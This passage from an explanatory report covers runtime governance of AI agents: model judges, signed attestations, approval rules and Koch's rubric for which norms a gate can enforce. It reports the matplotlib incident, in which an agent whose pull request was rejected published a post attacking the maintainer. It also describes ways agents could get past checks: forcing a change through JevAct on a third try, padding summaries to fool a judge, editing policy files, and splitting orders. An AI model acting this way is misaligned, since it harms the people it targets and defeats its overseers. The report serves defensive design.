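| The same request | Three options and no disclosure | No |
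| Another program calls the agent, with no person in the conversation | A flight and a hotel in a data format | Not applicable, because there is nobody to tell |
| A log of several agents, in which the "user" may or may not be a person | Three options | Not applicable, because the trace does not show whether the duty arose |

If the judge could answer only yes or no, it would have to mark the data exchange in the third row as either a violation or a success, and both would be wrong. The last two rows have the same verdict but call for different responses. A gate can ignore a rule that doesn't apply, but should probably send an undecidable case to a person. To distinguish these cases, Pitis and colleagues suggest asking about the precondition separately. Their governance test doesn't show how well the VFM recognises missing evidence, because all 304 "not applicable" labels in its main test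 set are for cases where the rule did not apply.

### One reading for many questions

An ordinary model may have to process the same conversation again for each question about an action. The VFM processes the context and the action once, stores the intermediate results, and attaches each question as a separate branch that can draw on the stored context but not on other questions. At the end of each branch, a small classifier gives a probability for each of the three verdicts. On a single high-end graphics processor, the 4-billion-parameter version answered 1,000 questions about a context of roughly 3,000 words in 1.8 seconds. That is far longer than a fixed rule takes, but short compared with the time an agent usually takes to write its next step.

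Because the branches are separate, adding or reordering questions cannot change the other verdicts. Judges that answer a whole checklist at once don't have this guarantee. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models on 49 annotated cases covering privacy, security and other regulatory criteria. The models agreed with the annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

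False alarms add up across criteria. If a gate checks each action against 50 criteria, each check wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the gate will block about 40% of good actions. A judge that seems accurate on each criterion may therefore be unusable with a full policy.

### The governance test

Pitis and colleagues made a benchmark of 52 regulatory questions because no suitable one existed. The questions come from five sources: Article 50 of the AI Act, the GDPR's Article 13 on informing people about data collection, the US rule on brokers' duties to retail customers, the US health-privacy rule on notices to patients, and the payment-card industry's security standard. They trained the VFM further (finetuned it) on 2,247 examples from the first three sources and kept the health and payment questions to test whether the training transferred to other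 rules.

All the interactions are synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each one together with a list of the criteria it was meant to satisfy or violate, and the labels follow from that list. Two other models audited the labels, leading to 26 corrections (2.7%). Three of the paper's authors then labelled 75 items without seeing the existing labels. Each of them agreed with the benchmark on whether a criterion was satisfied 87–92% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement was lower when they had to distinguish "no" from "not applicable". In 12 of the 18 cases where the benchmark's label differed from the most common human answer, the human answer was that the criterion did not apply, while the benchmark's label was that it was violated.

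Much of this disagreement went away once the annotators were told when each duty arises. Even then, all three rejected the label on 5 of the 75 items, and two rejected it on another 4. The share of wrong labels may therefore be between 7% and 12%.

On the three regulations it had trained on, the VFM gave the right verdict 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, and 68.3% for a version of the VFM without finetuning. The five-point lead over GPT-5.4 is small given how many of the labels may be wrong. The comparison also favours the VFM, because its training examples indicated when the benchmark's author considered each duty to apply, while GPT-5.4 had to infer this from the question.

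In the transfer test, the VFM scored 77.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%, but GPT-5.4 was slightly better at detecting violations. Slightly more than half of the items (496 of 951) apply questions from the three familiar regulations to new health and payment conversations, so the test only partly covers unseen law. The VFM's rate of false passes (violations it marked as satisfied) rose from 5.6% to 11.1%. A company that adds a new regulation will probably need to collect new training examples for it, or accept more misses until it does.

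### Real insurance calls

A harder test used 50 real telephone calls in which an assistant checked insurance benefits. The questions were about steps of the call, such as "Did the assistant ask the user for a reference number?" There were 417 answers to judge. Pitis and colleagues finetuned several versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 synthetic records. These versions were 83% to 87% accurate, compared with 47.5% for always answering "yes".

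But the finetuned models passed 19–26% of the real violations. Most of the VFM's false passes had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a company would not find them by sending only the doubtful verdicts to a person. If people reviewed the 30% of calls with the most uncertain verdicts, the share of violating calls with at least one detected violation would rise only from 84.7% to 87.4%. Using several copies of the model would not solve the problem either, because three separately trained copies all missed the violations in 4 of the 37 calls that had any.

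GPT-5.4 caught more of the violations than the VFM (86% against 75%), but fewer of its alarms were correct (60% against 82%). (The VFM's false-pass rate is lower than its miss rate because it marked some of the violations as "not applicable".) Pitis and colleagues conclude that verifiers of this kind suit monitoring and escalation better than enforcement on their own. The evidence supports this conclusion, because the verifiers made these errors on simple procedural questions about what was said on a call. It is much harder to judge whether a data transfer is necessary.

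### When smaller questions help

The third test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, each with its own list of about 14 written rules. A conversation fails if it breaks any of its rules. GPT-5.4 split each rule into an average of 1.5 small questions without seeing the conversations. For example, "Never use emojis" became "Did the agent use emojis?" The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses failures or raises false alarms.

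| Judge | What it received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VFM | Small questions | 0.885 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | The original rules | 0.922 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Small questions | 0.807 |
| VFM, then Gemma 4 | All the small questions, then the original wording of the three likeliest violations | 0.946 |

Splitting each rule into small questions raised the VFM's score but lowered Gemma's. The score of an earlier version of the VFM fell from 0.850 to 0.727 when it got each rule as a single question. Gemma's score fell with the small questions, almost entirely because it reported fewer failures. One plausible reason is that "Did the agent use emojis?" leaves out the prohibition, so a general model may not treat a "yes" as serious. A company that uses an off-the-shelf model as its judge should therefore test both the small questions and the policy's own wording on the same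 cases, rather than assume that the small questions are better.

The best result came from using both forms. The VFM's small questions narrowed the list, and the larger model then read the original text of the three rules most likely to be broken. The broken rule was always among the three. Replacing them with three random rules lowered the score to 0.675, so the selection mattered. But Gemma alone did slightly better on conversations with ten or fewer questions, so a company with a short policy may not need the first stage.

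Narrowing down which rules were broken is easier on DynaBench than it would be in practice, because every failing conversation breaks exactly one rule. On insurance calls with several violations, the VFM's top-ranked rule had been broken 68% of the time, and at least one of its top three had been broken 93% of the time. That is enough for a shortlist, but finding every violation requires further checking.

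### A gate with a judge in it

*Think Before You Act* (2026) puts a judge into a working gate, which its authors call JevAct. It differs from the fixed-rule systems in how it divides up the policy. A language model reads the policy in advance and produces three things for each tool that changes data:

- a short program that computes whatever the records can settle, such as the hours since a booking or the free baggage allowance
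- a list of 12 to 20 yes/no questions about things that only the conversation can show, such as whether the customer asked for the change or merely enquired about it
- a logical expression that combines the answers.

The expression is needed because splitting a rule into separate conditions can lose the logic that connects them. The airline in the benchmark allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last day, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or insurance covers the reason. A gate that required a "yes" to all four would refuse almost every legitimate cancellation. The compiled expression is true if at least one condition holds.

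At the gate, a small model named Kev gives the probability of "yes" for each question. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if that probability is 0.05 or lower. Uncertain answers therefore count in the agent's favour, which keeps false alarms rare but lets many errors through. On 260 labelled airline calls, 101 of them wrong, Kev caught 32 of the wrong ones and raised 2 false alarms. Of the 101 wrong calls, 42 met every criterion in the compiled questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and the errors concerned what the customer had asked for.

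If the program finds a violation or the expression is false, JevAct discards the proposal and gives the agent the reasons. The agent can then correct the call, ask the customer for more information or explain why it can't help. After rejecting a change twice, JevAct lets the next proposal through without a check. This prevents endless loops, but it also lets an agent get a forbidden change through by proposing it a third time. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide describes a safer approach, in which a denied agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

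The researchers tested the parts separately on the 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task.

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, whatever its merits | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| The program only | 68.0% |
| The program and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary code. The judge may have added a little, but two tasks in a single run are weak evidence. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back once helped as much as the full gate, so some of the benefit may come from having a second attempt.

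The largest gains came from telecoms support, where all eight agents improved. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the share for the stronger Opus 5.5 rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. But the main check in telecoms support flags agents that give up before trying every troubleshooting step, so it measures persistence more than compliance. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. On the airline tasks, which test whether changes follow the policy, four of six agents became more reliable and two became less reliable.

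### Agreement with lawyers

These benchmarks mostly test whether a step happened. Legal compliance often depends on whether the step was good enough, and lawyers disagree about that. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Each excerpt concerned one article of the AI Act, such as those on logging or human oversight. Three people from a team of six with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied. Ten models then scored the excerpts the same way.

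The models' agreement with the median human score ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement and was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.65, but this doesn't show that Gemini judged the excerpts better than they did, because the two figures come from different statistics and a median smooths out differences between individual experts. The experts disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one scored 1 and the other two scored 5. In a case like that, a model can match the majority even though there is no settled answer.

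Some models were also too lenient, which is the more dangerous error when a model decides whether an action can go ahead. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the median expert on 54% of the excerpts and below it on 2%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its other results worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o, which gave answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official committee did and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee had found. These are older models, and current ones may be stricter.

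Using several models as judges is a common remedy, but they can agree with each other without matching human judgment. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three recent models score how comprehensive analyses of human-rights cases were. The models agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did, yet each model's scores tracked the human consensus only weakly. Disagreement between models is more useful, as a sign that a case is hard. Such cases may be hard for people too. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) found that where three models disagreed about compliance with accounting standards, pairs of human analysts gave the same answer only 66% of the time. If only one person reviews such a case, another reviewer might well have decided it differently.

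For coding agents, a model judge's agreement with humans varies by criterion. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators and found agreement of 0.85 on a criterion about reading files, 0.37 on following instructions, and about zero on damage to the agent's environment. The last figure reflects how rare such damage was in the sample, and doesn't show that the judge was bad at spotting it. When almost every case is clean, two judges who call everything clean agree nearly all the time by chance, and a few disputed cases are enough to push the score to zero. A company therefore can't verify its judge on rare, serious violations by sampling ordinary work, and has to collect or construct examples of them.

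### Judging the loan-application change

The lending company could put questions like these to a judge before its agent's pull request goes through.

| Question | What the trace shows | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary state that customers' email addresses will go to an outside firm? | "Improve error logging" | No |
| Does the new code send out only the personal data needed to diagnose errors? | An email address with every error, and no explanation | Probably no |
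| Has a person approved the removal of the column? | No approval | No |
| Is the old column unused outside the engineering team? | Nothing either way | Not applicable, for lack of evidence |
| If the agent refused a loan, does the trace give the reasons? | The agent decided no loans | Not applicable |

A fixed rule can settle the approval question, so the company should use one. The first question needs a model, because the summary could describe the transfer in many ways. It is also the easiest to satisfy in the wrong way, since after a rejection the agent can add a sentence to the summary and pass while still sending out the email addresses. The company must therefore assess the privacy question separately and not count a better summary towards it.

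If the judge answered the privacy question by putting the probability that the email address is necessary at 0.3, JevAct's threshold would count that as "yes" and let the change through. The company would do better to pass the change only above a high probability, such as 0.95, and send everything else to its privacy officer. That would still miss confident errors like those on the insurance calls, so someone should also read a random sample of the changes that pass. The judge is also partly reading the agent's own account of its work, because the agent wrote the summary and the code comments. Pitis and colleagues did not test their verifier against agents trained to get past it.

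The last question would matter for an agent with a different job. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) contrasts an agent that summarises an applicant's file, leaving the decision to a person, with one that can deny the loan and so has to support a later explanation and review of the denial. "Not applicable" is the right verdict for this pull request, but it would be a serious error for an agent that can deny loans.

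If the gate treats every "not applicable" as harmless, it will delete the old column, which the compliance department may use for its yearly bias check. A better judge would not help, because nothing it can read shows whether the department uses the column, so someone has to ask. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) makes the same point about deployments and medical prescriptions, where the deciding facts are often in outside systems that the agent's software never consults.

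## Requiring approval and evidence from outside the agent

Someone at the lending company has to ask the compliance department whether it still uses the old column. The answer then has to reach the gate in a form that the agent can't invent, alter or reuse for a different change. An attestation from the department would do this. An attestation is a statement, signed by a party other than the agent, that a precondition of an action holds.

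Other institutions have long worked this way. Many banks have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. Many laboratories have a second person review a result before release, and release managers usually hold new software until testers have reported. Salfeld-Nebgen gives the example of controlled drugs in the US, where a prescription needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a different source. Nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, a company doesn't need to know why an agent wants to delete a column if it knows that a working backup exists and that nobody needs the data.

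The comparison is imperfect because an agent has no licence to lose. The risk of losing a licence deters doctors from abusing the procedure in ways that the paperwork would miss. Checks on an agent therefore have to rely more on evidence, and a person still has to answer for the result.

### From declared intent to execution

In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the agent plans freely but cannot carry out designated actions itself. A separate service, the hub, has the power to do so, and the agent must give it evidence.

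1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent asks each outside source, such as the test system, to confirm one precondition. The source signs its answer with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The signature covers the answer, the source's name, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
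3. The agent passes the statements to the hub. The hub rejects the request if a signature is invalid, if a statement belongs to another request or has expired, or if one is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the signed facts. In Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment example, the tests must have passed and must exercise at least 80% of the code, there must be two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scan must have found no critical or high-severity flaws. The hub refuses everything else.
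5. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It adds the decision and the evidence to a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the earlier ones, so changing an old entry invalidates all the later ones. An auditor can verify the signatures and rerun the rule.

Under some of the fixed rules described earlier, approval of a corrected comment would also have allowed the removal of a column. Tying each statement to one request prevents this, but only if the request describes the change precisely. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the signed test result doesn't identify the version of the code. If the request doesn't identify it either, the agent could collect its statements and then edit the code before deployment. The declared intent should therefore include a fingerprint of the exact code, and the hub should deploy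 only that version.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept, but no test of how the model performs with real agents.

### Who signs for the loan-application change

The lending company could require five signatures before the hub deploys the agent's pull request.

| Who signs | What the statement confirms | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | All tests pass on this version of the code | The agent weakened the tests |
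| A second engineer | They have read both changes and accept them | They only skimmed the code |
| Data-protection officer | Diagnosing errors requires the data sent to the log firm, and the contract covers it | The code sends more than the officer was told |
| Database team | A backup from the past hour contains the column, and a trial restore worked | Someone deletes the backup before anyone needs it |
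| Compliance department | Nobody uses the column, and the company has no duty to keep it | Nobody asked the analyst who runs the yearly bias check |

Suppose the data-protection officer refuses to sign because engineers could trace the errors with an internal customer number instead of an email address. When the agent makes that correction, the code's fingerprint changes, so the old statements no longer count and the agent has to start a new request. Rerunning the tests takes almost no effort, but asking the compliance department again about a column that hasn't changed wastes its time. The company would do better to split the pull request in two. The logging change would then need no backup, and the agent could remove the column without a privacy review of the logging.

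Expiry times also affect the order of work. The backup statement has to be recent because new applications keep changing the table, but the compliance department may take a day to reply. The agent should therefore collect the signatures that take longest before it gets the backup statement.

If the department replies that it does use the column, the hub blocks the deletion. But the hub can only verify who signed a statement, not whether the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent could assemble perfect evidence for something its user never wanted, or divide a harmful plan into steps that each qualify for approval.

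### The Five Primitives

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) divide the problem differently, into five parts: discovery (which agents exist), identity (which agent is asking), governance (whether it may act), attestation (what happened, in a form outsiders can check) and supply chain (what the agent is made of, and whether that has changed). They use "attestation" for a signed record written after a hub-like service has made a decision, whereas in Salfeld-Nebgen's model attestations are evidence that the hub needs before it decides.

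Their governance step evaluates the agent's identity and the details of the action but doesn't require outside parties to establish the facts, so it could approve removing the column without a backup. The discovery and supply-chain parts, however, cover cases that Salfeld-Nebgen's hub would miss. An agent that finds a working credential, as the PocketOS agent did, can act without asking the hub. If someone has tampered with an agent's tool descriptions, the agent can collect accurate evidence for a bad action. Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, runs the first four parts in private pilots, but its discovery doesn't yet search for unknown agents and its supply-chain analysis doesn't yet affect decisions.

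### Approval rules on code platforms

Code-hosting services offer much of this without a hub through branch protection, the merge-blocking rules described earlier. A code-owners file assigns parts of the repository to particular reviewers. In Microsoft's *Examples of implementing PR governance*, for instance, the security team reviews changes to the security folder. The lending company could make the data-protection officer an owner of the logging code and the database team an owner of the files that define the tables.

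The "plan gate" in the same Microsoft guide is supposed to block any pull request that lacks a plan with sections on risks and how to undo the change. But the script only checks that the blank plan template exists in the repository, so a pull request with no plan would pass.

GitHub's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers and opens pull requests, can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either. Otherwise an engineer could get around a rule that requires two people by having the agent write a change and then approving it herself. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer must approve the change if the repository requires approvals. But Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, infer from GitHub's documentation that required approvals are off by default.

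Agent Merge, a feature of GitHub's Copilot app, is a partial exception to the ban on merging. It lets a user tell an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the repository's rules allow. The user may give that instruction before the agent has written the last fixes. Unless the team has set GitHub to cancel approvals when new code arrives, those fixes can merge without anyone reading them.

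Coding agents differ in whether they require human approval. Farrag and Saber's comparison of four tools found that Claude Code's auto mode blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries it manually. Outside that mode, Claude Code only recommends a review, as does Devin. Cursor offers an agent that can itself approve changes below a risk level set by the customer. An agent that works through an engineer's own account is harder to control because its actions look the same in the logs as the engineer's, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out.

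### The matplotlib incident

Open-source projects face a harder version of the problem because anyone can send them a change. On 9 February 2026, an agent under the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request two days later because matplotlib bars agents from interacting directly with the project. The agent then published a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing him of insecurity.

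The control on merging worked, since the code never entered matplotlib. The harm came from publishing the post, which matplotlib's maintainers could not block. Only whoever ran the agent could have required someone else's approval before the post was published.

The same account also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks earlier. The policy covered people who use AI tools and answer for the results, but it had no rule for an agent without an accountable person behind it. Contributors recognised the account, and the project still rejected the change. Manita proposed a rule for such agents on 13 February, but SymPy had not adopted it by 7 May.

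### Six open-source policies compared

Manita and Amari compared the AI policies of six open-source bodies: SymPy, matplotlib, the compiler project LLVM, and the OpenInfra, Apache Software and Linux foundations. They scored each policy on six dimensions, using this scale:

- 0: the policy doesn't address the dimension
- 1: it mentions the issue but sets no working rule
- 2: it makes a recommendation
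- 3: it sets a mandatory rule that doesn't distinguish autonomous agents from people using AI
- 4: it sets a mandatory rule that explicitly covers autonomous agents
- 5: it also includes a way to verify or enforce that rule.

| Dimension | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | SymPy | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility for the contribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
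| Human oversight and understanding | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing and copyright | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainers' workload | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 30** | **20** | **18** | **18** | **12** | **10** | **7** |

The totals combine scores for two different aims. Apache and the Linux Foundation concentrate on legal risk and score 4 on licensing but 0 on oversight. SymPy and matplotlib have the opposite pattern because their policies are mainly meant to spare volunteers from reviewing poor code. A company looking for a model for approving agents' changes would learn little from the Linux Foundation's policy, but its low total doesn't make it a bad licensing policy.

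Some scores also don't fit the scale, which requires explicitly addressing autonomous agents for a 4 or 5. Manita and Amari write that only LLVM and matplotlib do this, yet the three foundations have five scores of 4 or 5 between them. Capping those scores at 3 would lower OpenInfra to 14, Apache to 9 and the Linux Foundation to 6. The order would stay the same, but OpenInfra would no longer tie with matplotlib. Manita also took part in SymPy's debate, and he and Amari recommend that independent coders repeat the scoring.

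LLVM has the most demanding oversight rule. Contributors must read and review all model-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". Manita and Amari take this to mean answering without going back to the AI, although the passage they quote doesn't include that condition. They consider the rule stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but not that they show they understand each output.

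The lending company could easily copy this rule. Before signing, the second engineer could ask the engineer who requested the change where the email addresses will go. If she doesn't know, the change isn't ready. The question works best in conversation, because she could paste a written question into a chatbot.

### Cost and delay

Every outside signature takes time, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the model doesn't suit routine, high-volume work. Oswal and Cadeddu describe the drawbacks of their own system in more detail. Each action has to wait for a network request, a policy decision and a written record. A governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though most of it can be reused for the next agent. If the central service fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop.

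Human attention is usually the scarcer resource. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended its HackerOne bug-bounty programme in February 2026, after reports reached about eight times the normal rate and none of them proved valid. None of the six policies limits how many contributions an agent can send. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. This is a sensible target for bugs that people notice, but it is less suitable for privacy, because the lending company could send email addresses to the log firm for years without an incident or a revert.

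Contributors can reduce reviewers' work by preparing the evidence. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, designed a file in which a project states its risk categories and the evidence that each requires. The contributor's agent assembles the evidence, the contributor confirms it and a maintainer verifies it. In a test, 15 reviewers identified the exact risk category in 37 of 38 cases with these materials and in 15 of 37 without them. The test shows that reviewers could find information more easily, but not that they rejected more bad changes. The evidence also comes from a contributor who wants the change accepted, so it can't replace a signature from the database team.

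The best answer to the objection that these requirements are too burdensome is to require signatures only where a mistake would be expensive or permanent. Correcting a help page needs only one of the five in the table, the test result. A change that could delete a column of customer data is worth delaying by a day.

### Which actions need evidence

That answer depends on someone sorting the actions correctly, and Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the sorting to the organisation. Singapore's list of triggers, such as irreversible actions and edits to sensitive data, is a reasonable start. The agent shouldn't do the sorting itself, because it could describe a change as "improve error logging" and avoid the privacy review. The organisation can instead base the decision on what the change affects, for example by requiring the database team's signature whenever a file that defines a table changes.

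Rules based on file paths miss some risks, since code that sends personal data abroad may sit in an ordinary file. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets a team write a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each path, and the rules can also use a model's judgement of how risky a change is. Where several rules apply, the strictest applies. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, argues that such models should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. This is a good principle because if the model overestimates the risk, a reviewer loses some time, and if it underestimates the risk, the change still gets the review that the fixed rules require.

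The policy file also needs protection. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn on Claude Approvals, and Mawer criticises the permissive starter policy for not protecting the files that steer agents. An agent that could edit either kind of file might lower the requirements for its own next change. Compliance staff should therefore own the policy file, and every change to it should need a person's approval.

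### Automated attesters

Many of the outside parties are software. This is no problem for a fact such as whether the tests passed, provided the agent can't change the tests or the system that runs them without a review. It is more of a problem for a judgement such as whether to approve a code change. Since 1 September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a pull request needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A few days earlier, Copilot became able to review pull requests written by bots, including GitHub's own cloud agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). GitHub still requires a person to review and merge that agent's work.

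Anthropic launched Claude Approvals in public beta on 23 November, according to *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026). Anthropic warns that if a policy requires no human approvals, a bot's pull request can merge without any person having looked at it. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the team makes Claude's approval depend on a separate code review.

A signature from a model adds little if the model makes the same mistakes as the agent. Separately trained copies of one verifier missed the same violations on some of the insurance calls described earlier, so a signature from a closely related model should count for less than one from a source with different information. A human signature doesn't prove that the signer read the change.

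Automated attesters can also stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The lending company could catch such a failure by regularly submitting a harmless test change that should fail, such as one that sends a fictional customer's email address to an outside server, and raising an alarm if any person or program signs for it.

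## The case that only some criteria can be checked action by action

Checking an action with a fixed rule, a model judge or a signed statement requires a question about that single action. Someone must first derive the question from a law or standard, and some criteria may not yield a good one. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation should decide which requirements belong at a gate and handle the rest through system design, human review and audits.

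Koch discusses the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and related ISO standards on risk, impact assessment and software lifecycles. None of them defines a language for rules, a list of action types or a model of how an agent runs, so a programmer cannot compile them into code. A company can satisfy one of them while its agent has no working controls.

Some norms are also harder than others to translate into fixed rules. Koch thinks that limits on access, logging, approval and data retention translate fairly well. Fairness, proportionality and effects on society depend on judgement in context, and a fixed rule could cover them only by replacing them with something much simpler.

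### Writing a norm as a control

Koch's method starts by rewriting each requirement as a control tuple, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The table shows Koch's example, a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, beside a backup rule that the lending company could write.

| Part | Meaning | Approved vendors | Backup before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | Procurement agent | Coding agent |
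| x | Type of action | Creating a purchase order | Deploying a change that drops a column |
| r | Protected resource or outside effect | Vendor record | Customer database |
| φ | Precondition | The vendor is on the approved list | A backup from the past hour contains the column, and a trial restore worked |
| δ | Decision: allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite | Allow or deny | Allow or deny |
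| ε | Evidence that the control produces | Signed record of the decision | Database team's signed statement |
| o | Accountable owner | Procurement department | Head of the database team |

Writing a requirement as a tuple shows which part of it is too vague to check. Suppose the lending company tries this with "changes must be fair to loan applicants". It can easily fill in the agent, the action and the database. But φ has to be a condition that someone can find true or false before the deployment, and "the change is fair" only repeats the requirement. The company could instead write "the compliance department has confirmed that it doesn't use the column". A gate can check that, but the condition covers only one way a change could be unfair. Koch recommends testing whether each control has "narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic".

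### The six rows of the rubric

The next step is to judge how well the requirement suits a check that runs before the action. Koch's rubric has six rows.

| Row | Suits a gate | Suits a gate poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The control must prevent the harm before the action runs | People can mostly assess the harm only afterwards |
| Observability before the action | Software can read the necessary facts and context | Critical context is missing or emerges later |
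| Determinacy of the rule | Someone can write a crisp operational rule | The policy needs open-ended interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement needed | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement in context is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | People can audit or correct the action later |
| Clarity of evidence | Logs show clearly what the control did and who was responsible | The evidence is ambiguous or hard to attribute |

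Timing and reversibility show whether a check needs to run before the action, while the other four rows show whether it can. Koch gives no weights for combining the rows, and a company that added them up could make the wrong choice. For example, the removal of the old column needs to be checked beforehand, but the gate can't determine whether the compliance department still uses the column. Averaging the rows would suggest a mediocre automatic check, when the company should stop the change and ask someone, which is also Koch's default for ambiguous decisions with a high impact.

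Koch then assigns each control to one or more of four layers. The first consists of design decisions that limit what the agent can reach. The second consists of checks on individual actions at a gate, and the third of audits and incident reviews of what has already happened. The fourth records the control's purpose, thresholds and owner.

### The procurement agent

The case study concerns an agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and asks for approval. Koch rates five requirements.

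| Requirement | Suitability for a gate | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 require human approval | High | An approval gate that checks the amount and who made the request |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials, and authorisation for each tool |
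| Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Recording during the run, then storage and replay |
| Supplier ranking should remain "fair, explainable, and contestable" | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions |

The first two requirements rate high because the facts are available in advance and the rules are precise. The rules still need careful wording. For example, an agent could split a €9,000 order into two of €4,500, so the spending rule has to add up recent orders to the same vendor. The rating stays high because this check needs only a running total, not judgement.

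Koch gives a single low rating to a requirement that combines three things, which makes the rating harder to assess and the checkable parts easy to overlook. A program can easily check whether the company stored the inputs and weights behind a ranking, or whether a rejected supplier received an address for complaints, but it can't easily check whether the ranking was fair or whether anyone would seriously reconsider a complaint.

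Koch presents a method but reports no experiment. The paper relies on public summaries of the ISO standards. It gives no data on whether two compliance officers would rate the same requirement alike, or whether companies that use the rubric have fewer violations. Older work in computer security, some of which Koch cites, gives stronger support for the claim that there are limits to what a gate can do.

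### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would violate a policy. A gate for an agent works this way. It knows what the agent has done so far, but not what the agent will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

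- each execution satisfies or violates the policy by itself, without reference to other executions
- once an execution has violated the policy, nothing that happens later can repair the violation
- every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, a technical term that isn't specific to AI safety. Schneider's simplest example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". If an agent sends a greeting, reads a customer file, calculates a total and then tries to send a report, the monitor allows the first three steps and stops the fourth. It can prevent the violation because the violation would occur at an identifiable step.

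A rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for is never definitely broken, because however long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver. Schneider shows that a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver. The same applies to a rule that an agent must report its own errors. A gate can block every other action until the agent sends the report, but the agent can still stop without sending it.

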